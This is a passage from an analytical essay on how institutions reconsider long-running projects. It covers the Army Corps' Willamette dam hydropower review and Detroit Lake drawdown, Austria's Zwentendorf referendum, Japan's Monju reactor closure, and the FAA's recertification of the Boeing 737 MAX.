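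The Corps had applied that test generously elsewhere. One measure would draw Cougar Reservoir down to an old diversion tunnel. In the Corps's model of 84 years of river flows, the dam would then generate power on only a few days. The Corps considered this measure beyond its current authority but kept it because it did not eliminate hydropower entirely. A measure could therefore count as serving an authorised purpose if it cut a dam's power generation almost to nothing, but not if it ended generation altogether.

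### What it would cost to stop

The Corps released its final supplement on 22 May 2026. Eugene Weekly's *Those Dammed Fish* (2026) reports that the supplement put the net loss from Willamette hydropower at more than $500 million over the next 30 years, or about $17 million a year. The supplement also found that stopping generation could cost much more. On 23 June the Corps decided to continue.

This is the private owner's calculation on a larger scale, comparing a loss from continuing with a greater loss from stopping. If the figures are right, it is a good reason to keep running a plant that should never have been built. The Corps's no-power option involved removing turbines and fitting valves to the pipes that feed them, since water would still have to pass through the dams. The draft warned that at some dams these changes would harm more fish than current operations do, partly by raising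 the level of dissolved gas in the water below. Two small communities would also lose an emergency source of electricity.

But the Corps compared running all eight power plants with closing all eight, although members of the public had asked it to examine each one separately. The cost of conversion and the value of the power surely differ from dam to dam, so a total for all eight can't show whether one or two plants should close. Congress had asked about the whole system, so the Corps did what the law required, but it was free to do more and had by then spent seven years on the review.

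Only Congress can alter or remove a dam's authorised purposes. This limit is generally sensible, because farmers and towns have made plans around what Congress promised them. Blue River suggests that the limit is looser in practice, since the Corps has left an authorised purpose there unfulfilled for more than half a century, although declining to install generators is not legally the same as removing them.

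### The Detroit drawdown

The June decision did change how the dams work. The Corps will carry out deep drawdowns at four reservoirs: Lookout Point, Cougar, Green Peter and Detroit. It is following a 2024 opinion in which the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency responsible for salmon, found that the Corps's plans would jeopardise the survival of Chinook and steelhead. Protecting fish has therefore reduced power generation while the Corps was confirming hydropower as a purpose.

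The planned drawdown at Detroit Lake has caused the most trouble, because the river below it supplies drinking water to Salem, the state capital. Of 246 public comments on the scope of the supplement, 133 concerned deep drawdowns and 30 concerned hydropower. When the Corps drew down Green Peter in 2023 and 2024, mud flowed downstream. The Corps plans to lower Detroit Lake in stages over several years, starting at 1,425 feet above sea level, a level that has not muddied the water in the past. It will go lower in the second year only if water quality holds up, and eventually aims to reach 1,395 feet, where young fish can reach the outlet. Collingridge recommended easily reversed steps of this kind.

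Local governments in Marion County went to court to stop the Detroit Lake drawdown, arguing that it would damage their water systems and kill fish. A federal judge let the Corps proceed in early November 2026, and the county planned to appeal (Land, 2026, *Federal judge allows Detroit Lake drawdown to move forward*). OPB's *Army Corps could begin Detroit Lake drawdown this weekend* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Corps did not expect its operations to affect the water systems. That is more confident than the draft from a year earlier, which predicted a moderate increase in sediment and adverse effects on how drinking-water plants operate.

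At that point the eight Willamette power plants were still authorised, with no end date. The Corps had reopened talks with the fisheries service in June to look for cheaper long-term measures. Congress was also considering another water bill, the *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose House text dates from the summer. These bills give legislators a regular opportunity to remove hydropower from the list of purposes but do not require them to do so.

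### How much the expiry date matters

When a private dam's licence runs out and nobody decides what happens next, the dam keeps running, just as a federal one does. Under a true sunset law, which ends a programme unless legislators renew it, the Klamath turbines would have stopped in 2006. Expiry alone therefore does not explain why the licensed dams were removed while the federal ones still generate power.

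The licence system does not bring more frequent reviews. The Corps' Willamette dams, which need no licence, went 39 years between system-wide studies, while a private dam can go 50 years between licensing decisions. Reviewers in both systems preferred to study how to run a dam rather than whether to keep running it. The Commission presumes that retirement is seldom worth considering, and the Corps considered ending hydropower only when Congress required it to.

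When a licence expires, a private owner has to apply for a new one and make a case under current law. Agencies that had no say when the dam was built can attach conditions, which the owner has to pay for. The two systems differ most on this point, because the Corps's managers do not lose their own money when a power plant runs at a loss, and they cannot give up hydropower even if they want to. PacifiCorp could decide that its dams were no longer worth keeping, but at the Willamette dams the people who know the costs have to persuade Congress, whose members face no deadline.

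The dams also serve different purposes. Edwards and the Klamath dams existed largely to make power, and little prevented their removal once that purpose weakened. The Willamette dams protect cities from floods and would stay even without turbines, so private dams that stopped generating but remained in place are a fairer comparison. The 68 orders ending licences between 2010 and 2022 suggest that private owners fairly often stop generating and leave the dam in place, usually because of cost.

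The expiry date therefore probably explains much of the difference in when people asked the question, and a smaller part of the difference in what they decided. The Corps finished Detroit Dam in 1953. If the dam had been under a 50-year licence, the Corps would have had to justify keeping the turbines in 2003, 17 years before Congress first asked about them. Annual licences could still have kept the turbines running since then.

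## Two finished reactors that were given up: Zwentendorf and Monju

Nuclear plant operators commonly carry out a full safety review every ten years, and American plants, like private American dams, also have licences that expire. Neither procedure covers whether anyone still wants the plant. Austria and Japan each gave up a finished reactor outside these procedures. Austrian voters stopped the Zwentendorf plant in 1978, before it produced any electricity. Japanese ministers closed the Monju reactor in 2016, after it ran for only 250 days in about two decades.

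### What the routine reviews ask

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a periodic safety review about ten years after a plant starts up and every ten years after that. The operator carries out the review and the national regulator checks it. In a 2025 draft of its guide *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA tells operators to compare the plant with current safety standards, which may be stricter than those of the year it opened. The draft divides the review into 14 "safety factors".

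| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | Design; actual condition of its parts; whether equipment will work when needed; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Effects of specified accidents; probability of accidents; hazards such as fires and floods |
| Experience | The plant's own safety record; lessons from other plants and from research |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; operating limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
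| Environment | Effects of the plant's radiation on its surroundings |

At the end of a review, the operator and regulator agree on a list of repairs and "reasonably practicable" improvements. The regulator also decides whether the safety case behind the licence is still valid, so the review can in principle lead to closure, but only on safety grounds.

The IAEA cites changes in the population and industry around a plant as one reason for the ten-year interval between reviews. Reviewers should therefore notice if a town has grown up beside the reactor, because more people would need to escape in an accident. None of the 14 factors covers whether anyone still needs the electricity, for example after the local factories have closed. Under the guide, reviewers look ahead to the next review or to "the end of planned operation", but others set that plan.

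The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first licenses a plant for up to 40 years and can then extend the licence by up to 20 years at a time. The renewal rules grew out of research on ageing. According to the NRC's history of them, a technical group found many ageing effects "readily manageable" and no obstacle to running plants for longer. The NRC issued its first renewal rule in 1991, and when it revised the rule, it wrote in the Federal Register (1995) that renewal should focus on "the management of the effects of aging". An applicant must identify the parts that need attention as they age and propose how to keep them working, according to an NRC summary (2024). NRC staff also study the environmental effects of another term, using a list of issues that the agency updated in the Federal Register (2024). State governments and power companies decide whether the electricity is still needed.

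Recent changes have not added that question. The IAEA's draft extends periodic reviews to plants in permanent shutdown, which the 2013 version, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, largely left out. In the United States, a presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rule with 17 measures, one of which concerns the terms of renewed licences. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to make revisions to NEPA use in recent executive order rulemaking* (2026) reports that a few days later the NRC also proposed to streamline its environmental reviews.

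A third rule is already final. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, it generally sets a 12-month schedule for contested licence renewals when the hearing is announced on or after 3 December 2026. Opponents will probably have less time to challenge a renewal, even on the safety and environmental grounds that the NRC accepts.

### Why safety regulators leave the question alone

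This narrow scope is sensible. Japan created its Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, to protect the public and the environment. The first principle in its *FY 2015 Annual Report* is to base decisions on scientific and technical information, "free from any outside pressure or bias". A regulator that also judged whether the country needed a plant might overlook a fault in one it thought indispensable, or exaggerate a fault in one it thought useless. Deciding whether a plant is needed also involves electricity prices, jobs and imported fuel, and voters can hold a government responsible for those more easily than they can a panel of specialists.

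This division of labour works only if somebody else asks the question. A government that approved a reactor decades ago usually has no set date by which it must reconsider that decision, and the public may take each successful safety review as fresh approval of the plant. Risk is also hard to judge without considering benefit, because people may accept a small chance of an accident only if they need the electricity.

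The objection shows that some institution must be responsible for the question, but the regulator is probably the wrong one. A parliament could consider it on a fixed date, using the regulator's findings on safety, without asking engineers to settle energy policy. In Austria, parliament handed the decision to voters because the parties could not agree.

### How Zwentendorf came to a vote

Zwentendorf stands on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* recounts that politicians and scientists had pushed for nuclear power since the 1950s, while the electricity industry hesitated. Austria had no uranium and could still build cheap hydroelectric dams. Supporters wanted the country to have a share in a promising industry and expected it to bring low electricity prices, economic growth and secure jobs. Employers, trade unions and the two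 big parties all agreed, so hardly anyone questioned the decision to build. In the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent.

By 1976, local protests had grown into a national movement. The government assumed that critics lacked information, so that autumn it held a series of public evenings where experts would explain the arguments for and against. Opponents filled the halls and argued with the experts in front of the national press, and the movement grew. In January 1978, after activists discovered plans for a secret delivery, the fuel had to arrive by helicopter.

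Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority in parliament and could have approved Zwentendorf's start-up alone, but they wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for a project both parties had backed. The conservatives' leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks in the summer of 1978. His party still supported nuclear energy in principle, but now held that the safety questions were unresolved. Bayer thinks the party also hoped to use the issue in the next election, as the Swedish opposition had done in 1976.

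Kreisky had previously rejected a referendum, but it now offered him a way out. On 7 July parliament passed a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy that would let Zwentendorf start, and put the law to a popular vote. *The AAI-Page* (1998), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, describes the vote as the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

### The referendum of 5 November 1978

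About 50.5% of voters, or 1,606,308 people, voted against starting Zwentendorf and 1,576,839 voted for it, although polls had predicted a clear majority in favor. Turnout was 64%, and the plant would have opened if 15,000 of its opponents had voted for it.

The vote varied widely by province, from 84.4% against in Vorarlberg, in the far west, to 55.4% in favor in Vienna, the nearest big city to the plant. People in Vorarlberg had fought a planned Swiss reactor just across the border earlier in the decade, and their main newspaper had opposed nuclear power throughout. Industrial areas tended to vote yes and farming areas no.

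Voters in the Zwentendorf referendum could consider anything they liked, so its scope was far wider than that of any periodic safety review. The Österreichische Mediathek, Austria's national audiovisual archive, lists economic need, safety, social effects and waste storage among the disputed points. But voters could answer only yes or no. They could not ask for better safety equipment or a few years' delay, and the count does not show which argument persuaded them.

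Some voters may have been voting on Kreisky rather than the plant, because he hinted shortly before the referendum that he might resign if he lost. *1974–1978*, the House of Austrian History's account of the protests, describes the People's Party as turning anti-nuclear "overnight" and campaigning harder after this hint. According to Bayer, however, the party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and Taus was the only one of its leaders to declare a clear no. Many voters in conservative districts stayed at home. Bayer thinks they included supporters of nuclear power whose party had given them no reason to vote.

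Bayer's explanation fits the turnout better, though neither account can show how individual voters decided. On either account, the vote is weak evidence that most Austrians had concluded the country did not need the plant, but it did settle what the government would do. Kreisky accepted the result and remained chancellor, and in 1979 his party had its best election since the war.

### The ban and the attempts to lift it

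On 15 December 1978 parliament unanimously passed a law that forbids building plants that generate electricity by nuclear fission, or starting existing ones (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978). Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* says the law requires the government to consult citizens before any future plant, but the text contains no such rule. The two big parties promised this consultation in parliamentary debates.

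Because of that promise, either side could still hope for a second vote, and the owners kept the plant in working order. In 1980 trade unions led a popular petition to repeal the ban. Public opinion moved towards opening the plant over the next few years. Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried to arrange another referendum in March 1985 but failed, and the owners agreed that month to liquidate the company. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended any remaining chance of a reversal.

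The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999) made the ban on nuclear power plants harder to lift by putting it in the constitution, and added a ban on nuclear weapons. Chernobyl and the political parties did more to bring about this law than the 1978 referendum, whose result 15,000 voters could have reversed. Bayer argues that Austrians now remember the vote as the start of a national consensus that did not exist until 1986.

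### Who paid for Zwentendorf

The project cost about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion), including upkeep until the liquidation. The company that owned the plant argued that the ban amounted to expropriation. It claimed about 7.2 billion schillings plus demolition costs and interest, according to a court record on the legal site JUSLINE. A regional court agreed in 1984 that the state owed compensation. The Supreme Court then asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could lawfully make one company bear a burden for everyone's benefit.

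The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge five weeks before Chernobyl (VfGH, 1986). It found that the loss fell entirely on the public bodies that ultimately owned the company, so parliament had not made a private owner bear a loss for the public good. American dam owners made a similar complaint about closure without payment but had a stronger case, because many of them were private companies.

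The vote came after the builders had spent nearly all the money, but before anyone had started the reactor. Once a reactor runs, its core becomes intensely radioactive, and its owner has to pay for decades of careful dismantling. Because Zwentendorf never ran, the liquidators could sell its unused fuel rods, and its owners could safely leave the building standing.

The energy company EVN bought the plant in 2005. Engineers, mainly from German plants of the same design, train there in areas that would be too radioactive to enter freely in a working reactor. The Vienna Doctoral School in Physics' *Visit @ AKW Zwentendorf* (2025) notes that workers also practise decommissioning there. EVN has added solar panels with a peak output of about 450 kilowatts, compared with the roughly 1,500 times as much that the reactor was meant to produce.

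### Monju's short working life

Monju was a fast breeder reactor, built in Fukui Prefecture on the Sea of Japan as a step toward a new kind of power station. A fast breeder turns uranium-238, the common form of uranium that cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, and can make more fuel this way than it uses. Japan planned to extract plutonium from the used fuel of ordinary reactors, a process called reprocessing, and use it to start a fleet of breeders. The plan depended on breeders becoming cheap enough to compete with ordinary reactors, which they never did.

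Japanese engineers began the preliminary design in 1968, and Monju first supplied electricity in August 1995. It used liquid sodium, which burns in air, to carry heat away from the core. In December 1995, about 700 kilograms of sodium leaked from a cooling loop and caused a fire. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped, but the operator tried to hide the extent of the damage (World Nuclear News, *New operator sought for Japan's Monju reactor*). The reactor stayed shut for more than 14 years, until May 2010. That August, a fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel, and workers needed almost a year to retrieve it.

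In 2012 it emerged that the operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), had missed equipment checks required by safety regulations. *Monju Fast-Breeder Reactor Set for Decommissioning*, an article on Nippon.com, puts the number of missed checks at 9,679. Sources put the total pieces of equipment at 39,000 or 49,000, so the JAEA had neglected roughly a fifth to a quarter of them. In May 2013 the NRA ordered the JAEA to fix its maintenance and barred it from preparing to restart the reactor.

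The JAEA reported that autumn that it had finished the work. The NRA disagreed, and the JAEA submitted a completely revised report at the end of 2014. Inspectors then found that the JAEA had not properly ranked many devices by their importance to safety. More than 50 of the plant's monitoring cameras also turned out not to work.

### The recommendation of November 2015

On 13 November 2015 the NRA formally advised the science minister, whose ministry oversaw Monju, that the JAEA was not qualified to run the reactor. It asked the ministry to do one of two things within about six months:

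1. find another organisation able to operate Monju safely;
2. if that proved too difficult, "thoroughly review whole concept of Monju" so as to reduce its risks.

The NRA had never used this power before. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, explained at the time that the recommendation had no legal force but that the ministry had to respond. The forum's summary of the second option included possible decommissioning. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, would not comment when reporters asked whether the NRA meant decommissioning.

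The NRA kept to its safety mission throughout. It objected to Monju's operator, and a competent new one would have resolved the objection. It did not discuss whether Japan needed breeder reactors or whether Monju was worth the money. Nor did it find the site unsuitable. A month earlier, one of its panels had concluded that a fault under the reactor was probably inactive.

### The search for an operator and a role

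Burnie and Schneider report in *Monju operator unfit for purpose* that the JAEA's president told the NRA that nobody else could manage Monju. This was a poor defence of the JAEA, but no other operator was found.

The science ministry set up a committee, which reported in May 2016. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the committee listed five requirements for a new operator, including a safety plan suited to a research reactor, good maintenance and strong governance. The operator also had to continue and advance the technology that the JAEA had developed. The committee therefore assumed that the project would continue. Outside government, a citizens' committee had been discussing the NRA's recommendation since February and published its own conclusions on 9 May. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center describes its work in *Recommendation on “Fast Breeder Reactor MONJU” by Citizens’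 Study Committee*.

None of Japan's nuclear power companies would take over Monju. Their refusal is significant because they would eventually have had to buy and run commercial breeders. It does not prove that the reactor was useless, since they had no experience with sodium cooling and strong reasons to avoid the liability.

Monju's supporters had already found other uses for it. Takubo and von Hippel describe in *Future of Japan's Monju plutonium breeder reactor under review* how, after breeders failed commercially, supporters proposed using fast reactors to destroy plutonium and other long-lived elements that would otherwise go into underground waste stores. Fast neutrons can split some of these elements that the slow neutrons in ordinary reactors cannot. But Japanese and French officials responsible for the waste had concluded that destroying these elements would hardly reduce the danger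 to surface water from deeply buried material. Under a 2014 agreement, Monju was also to test fuel for ASTRID, a fast reactor that France planned to build.

A new use can be a good reason to keep an old system, as it was for Safeguard's long-range radar. But that radar already worked, whereas Monju's supporters had to weigh its new uses against the full cost of repairing it.

### What each choice would cost

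Japan had already spent more than ¥1 trillion on Monju, about $10 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Estimates of the further costs were also large.

| Choice | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improvements needed for a restart, taking ten years | ¥580 billion | Government, 2016 |
| Operating Monju for ten years | ¥600 billion | Cabinet Secretariat, August 2016 |
| Decommissioning, early estimate | ¥300 billion | JAEA, 2012 |
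| Decommissioning over 30 years | More than ¥375 billion | Government, 2017 |
| Maintaining the idle reactor | ¥20 billion a year | Nippon.com, 2016 |

The first two figures may be versions of the same estimate, so adding them could count the same costs twice. Both were uncertain because Japan had not yet written its post-Fukushima safety standards for fast reactors. Takubo and von Hippel add that upgrading the factory that made Monju's fuel would cost nearly ¥100 billion. Some of the fuel already in the reactor had also deteriorated. Slightly more than half of its plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14 years, decayed between the 1995 shutdown and the 2010 restart, and operators had to replace 60% of the core before restarting the reactor.

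High closing costs are a weaker reason to keep a fast reactor than to keep a dam, because somebody has to remove the reactor's fuel and sodium sooner or later. Restarting Monju would have postponed the ¥375 billion decommissioning bill without cancelling it. Ignoring inflation, interest and the value of the electricity, closing Monju would cost Japan ¥375 billion, while restarting it first would add ¥580 billion, for a total of ¥955 billion.

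Keeping Monju idle was also expensive. At ¥20 billion a year, 19 years of upkeep would have cost more than the entire ¥375 billion decommissioning plan, and the reactor would still have needed dismantling. According to World Nuclear News' *Monju decommissioning plan approved*, ¥225 billion of the total is for maintenance during the 30 years of work, ¥135 billion is for dismantling, and ¥15 billion is for removing the fuel and preparing the site.

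### From competence to purpose

On 21 September 2016 the ministers responsible for nuclear policy took the first step towards closing Monju, and the government announced its formal decision in December. It adopted a basic decommissioning plan in June 2017. A finding that the JAEA had neglected Monju's maintenance would not automatically have led to these decisions.

After the NRA banned preparations for a restart, delay no longer favoured the reactor. Unlike a dam on an annual licence, Monju earned nothing during the delay, and it cost ¥20 billion a year. The NRA then recommended finding a new operator within a set time, with a wider review to follow if the search failed. When the power companies declined to take over, the science ministry could no longer treat the problem as a change of management. The Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister, compared the options, and officials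 had to weigh the cost of a restart against what Monju might still achieve.

The second half of the recommendation probably mattered a great deal. If the NRA had only rejected the JAEA, the ministry could have promised another round of reforms, as the JAEA had been doing since 2013. Money also mattered, because a cheap restart might well have attracted an operator or persuaded the government to create one. The case is therefore better evidence that a safety regulator can force a government to reconsider a reactor's purpose than that the regulator's finding determines what the government decides.

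### The fast reactor policy after Monju

The ministers kept Monju's purpose even though they gave up the reactor. At their September meeting, they agreed to continue recycling nuclear fuel and to draw up plans for a new fast reactor before formally closing Monju. They also set up a committee of government and business representatives, under the industry minister, to work out the next steps. Japan was expected to seek a role in France's ASTRID project, but France shelved it in 2019.

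Monju was only a small part of what depended on this policy. Japan had also built a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, originally to separate plutonium to fuel breeders. By 2016 the plant's opening had been delayed by a total of 20 years. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission had estimated in 2011 that running it would cost about ¥200 billion a year, and the plutonium would be worth less than the cost of making it into fuel. The government still passed a law to secure money for reprocessing even if power companies went bankrupt.

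Takubo and von Hippel, who oppose the programme, suggest several reasons for its survival. Reprocessing brings jobs and subsidies to poor rural areas, and some Japanese value the ability to make plutonium as a potential nuclear deterrent. Officials who ended the programme would also have to admit that they had wasted tens of billions of dollars. That last reason would be an example of escalation of commitment, though the evidence for it is indirect. A government that imports most of its energy could also sincerely believe that fast reactors deserve another attempt, and one badly run prototype does not refute that belief. The economic record is a stronger objection. France, Germany, Britain and the United States had all cancelled their prototype breeders in the 1980s and 1990s, and the ministers who decided on Monju did not have to explain why a Japanese successor would do better.

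## Recertifying the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020

Japan's nuclear regulator objected only to Monju's operator, but its objection led ministers to reconsider the reactor itself. The recertification of the Boeing 737 MAX was also a safety review that affected more than safety. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX in March 2019 and spent 20 months examining it. The agency then let the MAX fly again but required its pilots to train in a simulator. This undercut one of Boeing's main selling points, that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training.

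### How a new version inherits an old approval

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, in which a regulator confirms that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA (2020) explains in its summary of the MAX review that manufacturers in the United States propose how to show that a design meets each rule, then do most of the analysis and testing themselves. FAA officials review selected results or delegate the approval to company employees authorised to act for the agency. Each aircraft built to the approved design then receives its own certificate.

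The rules become stricter over time. A new design must meet the latest versions, but a manufacturer can also ask the FAA to approve a modified aircraft as a change to an existing type. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which contains the findings of an international panel set up after the crashes, describes how this "changed product rule" works. Officials start by assuming that the modified aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer can use an older version of a rule in three situations:

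- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question;
- meeting the newer version would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft design needs a new type certificate only if the change is "substantial", meaning so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the whole design again.

Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in June 2012, and the FAA granted it on 8 March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA had certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX had to meet a mix of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between.

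The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. It blamed the rule and its guidance instead. The guidance on what counts as substantial dealt mainly with large structural changes and left out changes to software or to the crew's role. Officials also examined the parts that a change affected, but not the existing parts that could affect how the change worked. They therefore didn't review the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, which were the same as on the previous 737, even though a false reading from one of them could now push the nose down.

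### An airliner for pilots who already flew the 737

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the MAX with pilots trained on the previous version, the 737 Next Generation (NG), without paying for more simulator sessions. AVweb's *FAA To Require Sim Training on 737 MAX* calls Boeing's insistence on this a central part of the controversy over the aircraft. Under Boeing's plan, NG pilots would need only "level B" training in the differences, which they could do on a computer.

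Boeing also used the MAX's similarity to the NG to argue for exceptions to newer rules, including the rule on cockpit alerts. It told the FAA that differences between the models might confuse pilots. That concern is sensible for pilots who fly both, but Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found this assumption unwarranted. Air Canada, for example, bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

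FAA officials asked whether the many small changes, taken together, might require more than level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them together and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than the 737 NG's, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allowed in tight turns and close to a stall (when the wings lose lift because the nose is too high). Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it. This satisfied the rule on column forces and helped the MAX feel like the NG.

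In its original form, MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The aircraft had two vanes, but a signal from one was enough to activate MCAS.
2. MCAS activated if the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle rose above a threshold that depended on speed.
3. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed. A full movement took about nine seconds.
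4. If the pilot countered the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS reset. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it moved the stabiliser again if the vane still gave a high reading.

The fourth step made a faulty vane especially dangerous, because MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount each time, wherever it already was. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees from where it started after three rounds. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement.

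Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, as on a military tanker version of its 767. During test flights, it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser had to move further. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

Early in 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from its draft pilot manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed therefore did not fully understand MCAS. Its approval of level B training, which pilots could complete through computer lessons, is weak evidence that those lessons were enough.

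### Two crashes and an interim fix

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes gave readings 21 degrees away from the other's, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. In response, the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. By the end, the flight recorder showed 103 pounds of force on the controls, and the pilots could not hold altitude.

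The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault. They switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, which the FAA took as evidence that an average crew could handle it. On 7 November the agency ordered airlines, as an interim measure, to add a revised emergency procedure to the flight manual, and the MAX kept flying.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited an earlier case in which a new procedure had not worked. After a 2005 crash involving a 737, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a particular warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched a crew hear the horn and leave their masks off.

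On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. The FAA did so on 13 March, after physical evidence and satellite data suggested a link between the two crashes. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) describes the grounding as the longest of a jetliner in US history. It reversed the default, so the MAX would now stay on the ground in the United States until the FAA decided otherwise.

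### Who reviewed what

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review under Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. They examined how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls and suggested improvements to the process. The FAA said it would not use their work to decide whether the aircraft should return to service.

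The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the MAX's whole history and released its final report in September 2020. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report also cited production pressures and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which did not bind the FAA.

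Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA examined Boeing's proposed changes and did not delegate any approvals to the company's employees. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work. They still depended heavily on Boeing's evidence. The FAA counts about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, compared with more than 4,000 hours of company testing. A separate board of specialists also checked the redesign. Its members, some from other government agencies, had not worked on the original certification.

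Regulators in Canada, Brazil and the European Union did their own reviews using the same data, and each country decided for itself when to let the MAX fly again. Some foreign regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stall warning, which noisily shakes the control column, by pulling a circuit breaker. FAA crews tried this in 42 simulator tests. They could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and one pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created new hazards. The FAA rejected the idea because it considered pulling the breaker more dangerous than the noise.

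### What Boeing had to change

The FAA identified seven safety issues. The main changes to the software and alerts were as follows.

| Feature | Original MAX | Revised MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Vane signals | One faulty vane could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both vanes and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| Repetition | MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches | MCAS activates once for each rise in the angle of attack |
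| Total movement | Repeated movements could overpower the pilot | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
| Warning that the vanes disagree | Worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge | Works on every aircraft |

Boeing also added a monitor to catch a rare computer fault that could move the stabiliser, and revised or added eight emergency procedures. When FAA staff reviewed the entire stabiliser control system again, they found that some wires ran closer together than a 2007 rule allowed, and Boeing had to reroute them in 12 areas of the aircraft. The rule had applied to the MAX from the start, so the original certification had missed the problem.

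The FAA classed the MCAS redesign as neither a substantial nor a significant change. Boeing therefore had to meet the same mix of old and new rules as in 2017, and the FAA had no reason under the changed-product rule to ask whether that mix was still acceptable. The classification is reasonable for a software repair judged by itself.

### The simulator requirement

At first, the objective of avoiding simulator training seemed likely to remain in place. FAA pilots tested an early version of the new software in March 2019 and found that the MAX handled the same as the NG, even when MCAS had failed. In April, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA's training board had concluded that pilots would not need additional simulator sessions.

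Boeing then had to modify the software several more times, so the board repeated its evaluation, this time with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (2020) reported that the proposed training, published that October, included five simulator scenarios. The training applied both to pilots returning to the MAX and to pilots switching to it. The FAA made simulator training mandatory when it ended the grounding on 18 November 2020. Pilots had to practise recovering from a stall with MCAS active and handling a stabiliser that moves when it should not.

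According to the FAA, Boeing itself proposed the required simulator session, as one-time "special training", because the MAX had been out of service for more than a year. The official level of difference between the two models did not change, and neither did the simulator requirements for pilots' later refresher courses. The FAA therefore never ruled that Boeing's objective had been wrong.

The long grounding explains why returning pilots needed practice, but not why NG pilots moving to the MAX for the first time needed it too. For those pilots, the requirement removed the saving Boeing had promised airlines. In a notice to its inspectors, the FAA also added simulator exercises to NG pilots' training, because the two models had similar warning and stabiliser systems. This reduced the extra burden of choosing the MAX over the NG, but only by making NG training more demanding.

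The grounding probably helped change Boeing's position on simulator training. Before the crashes, avoiding that training made the MAX easier to sell. Once the fleet was grounded, another argument over training could have delayed its return, and the savings from skipping the training were worth little while airlines could not fly the aircraft.

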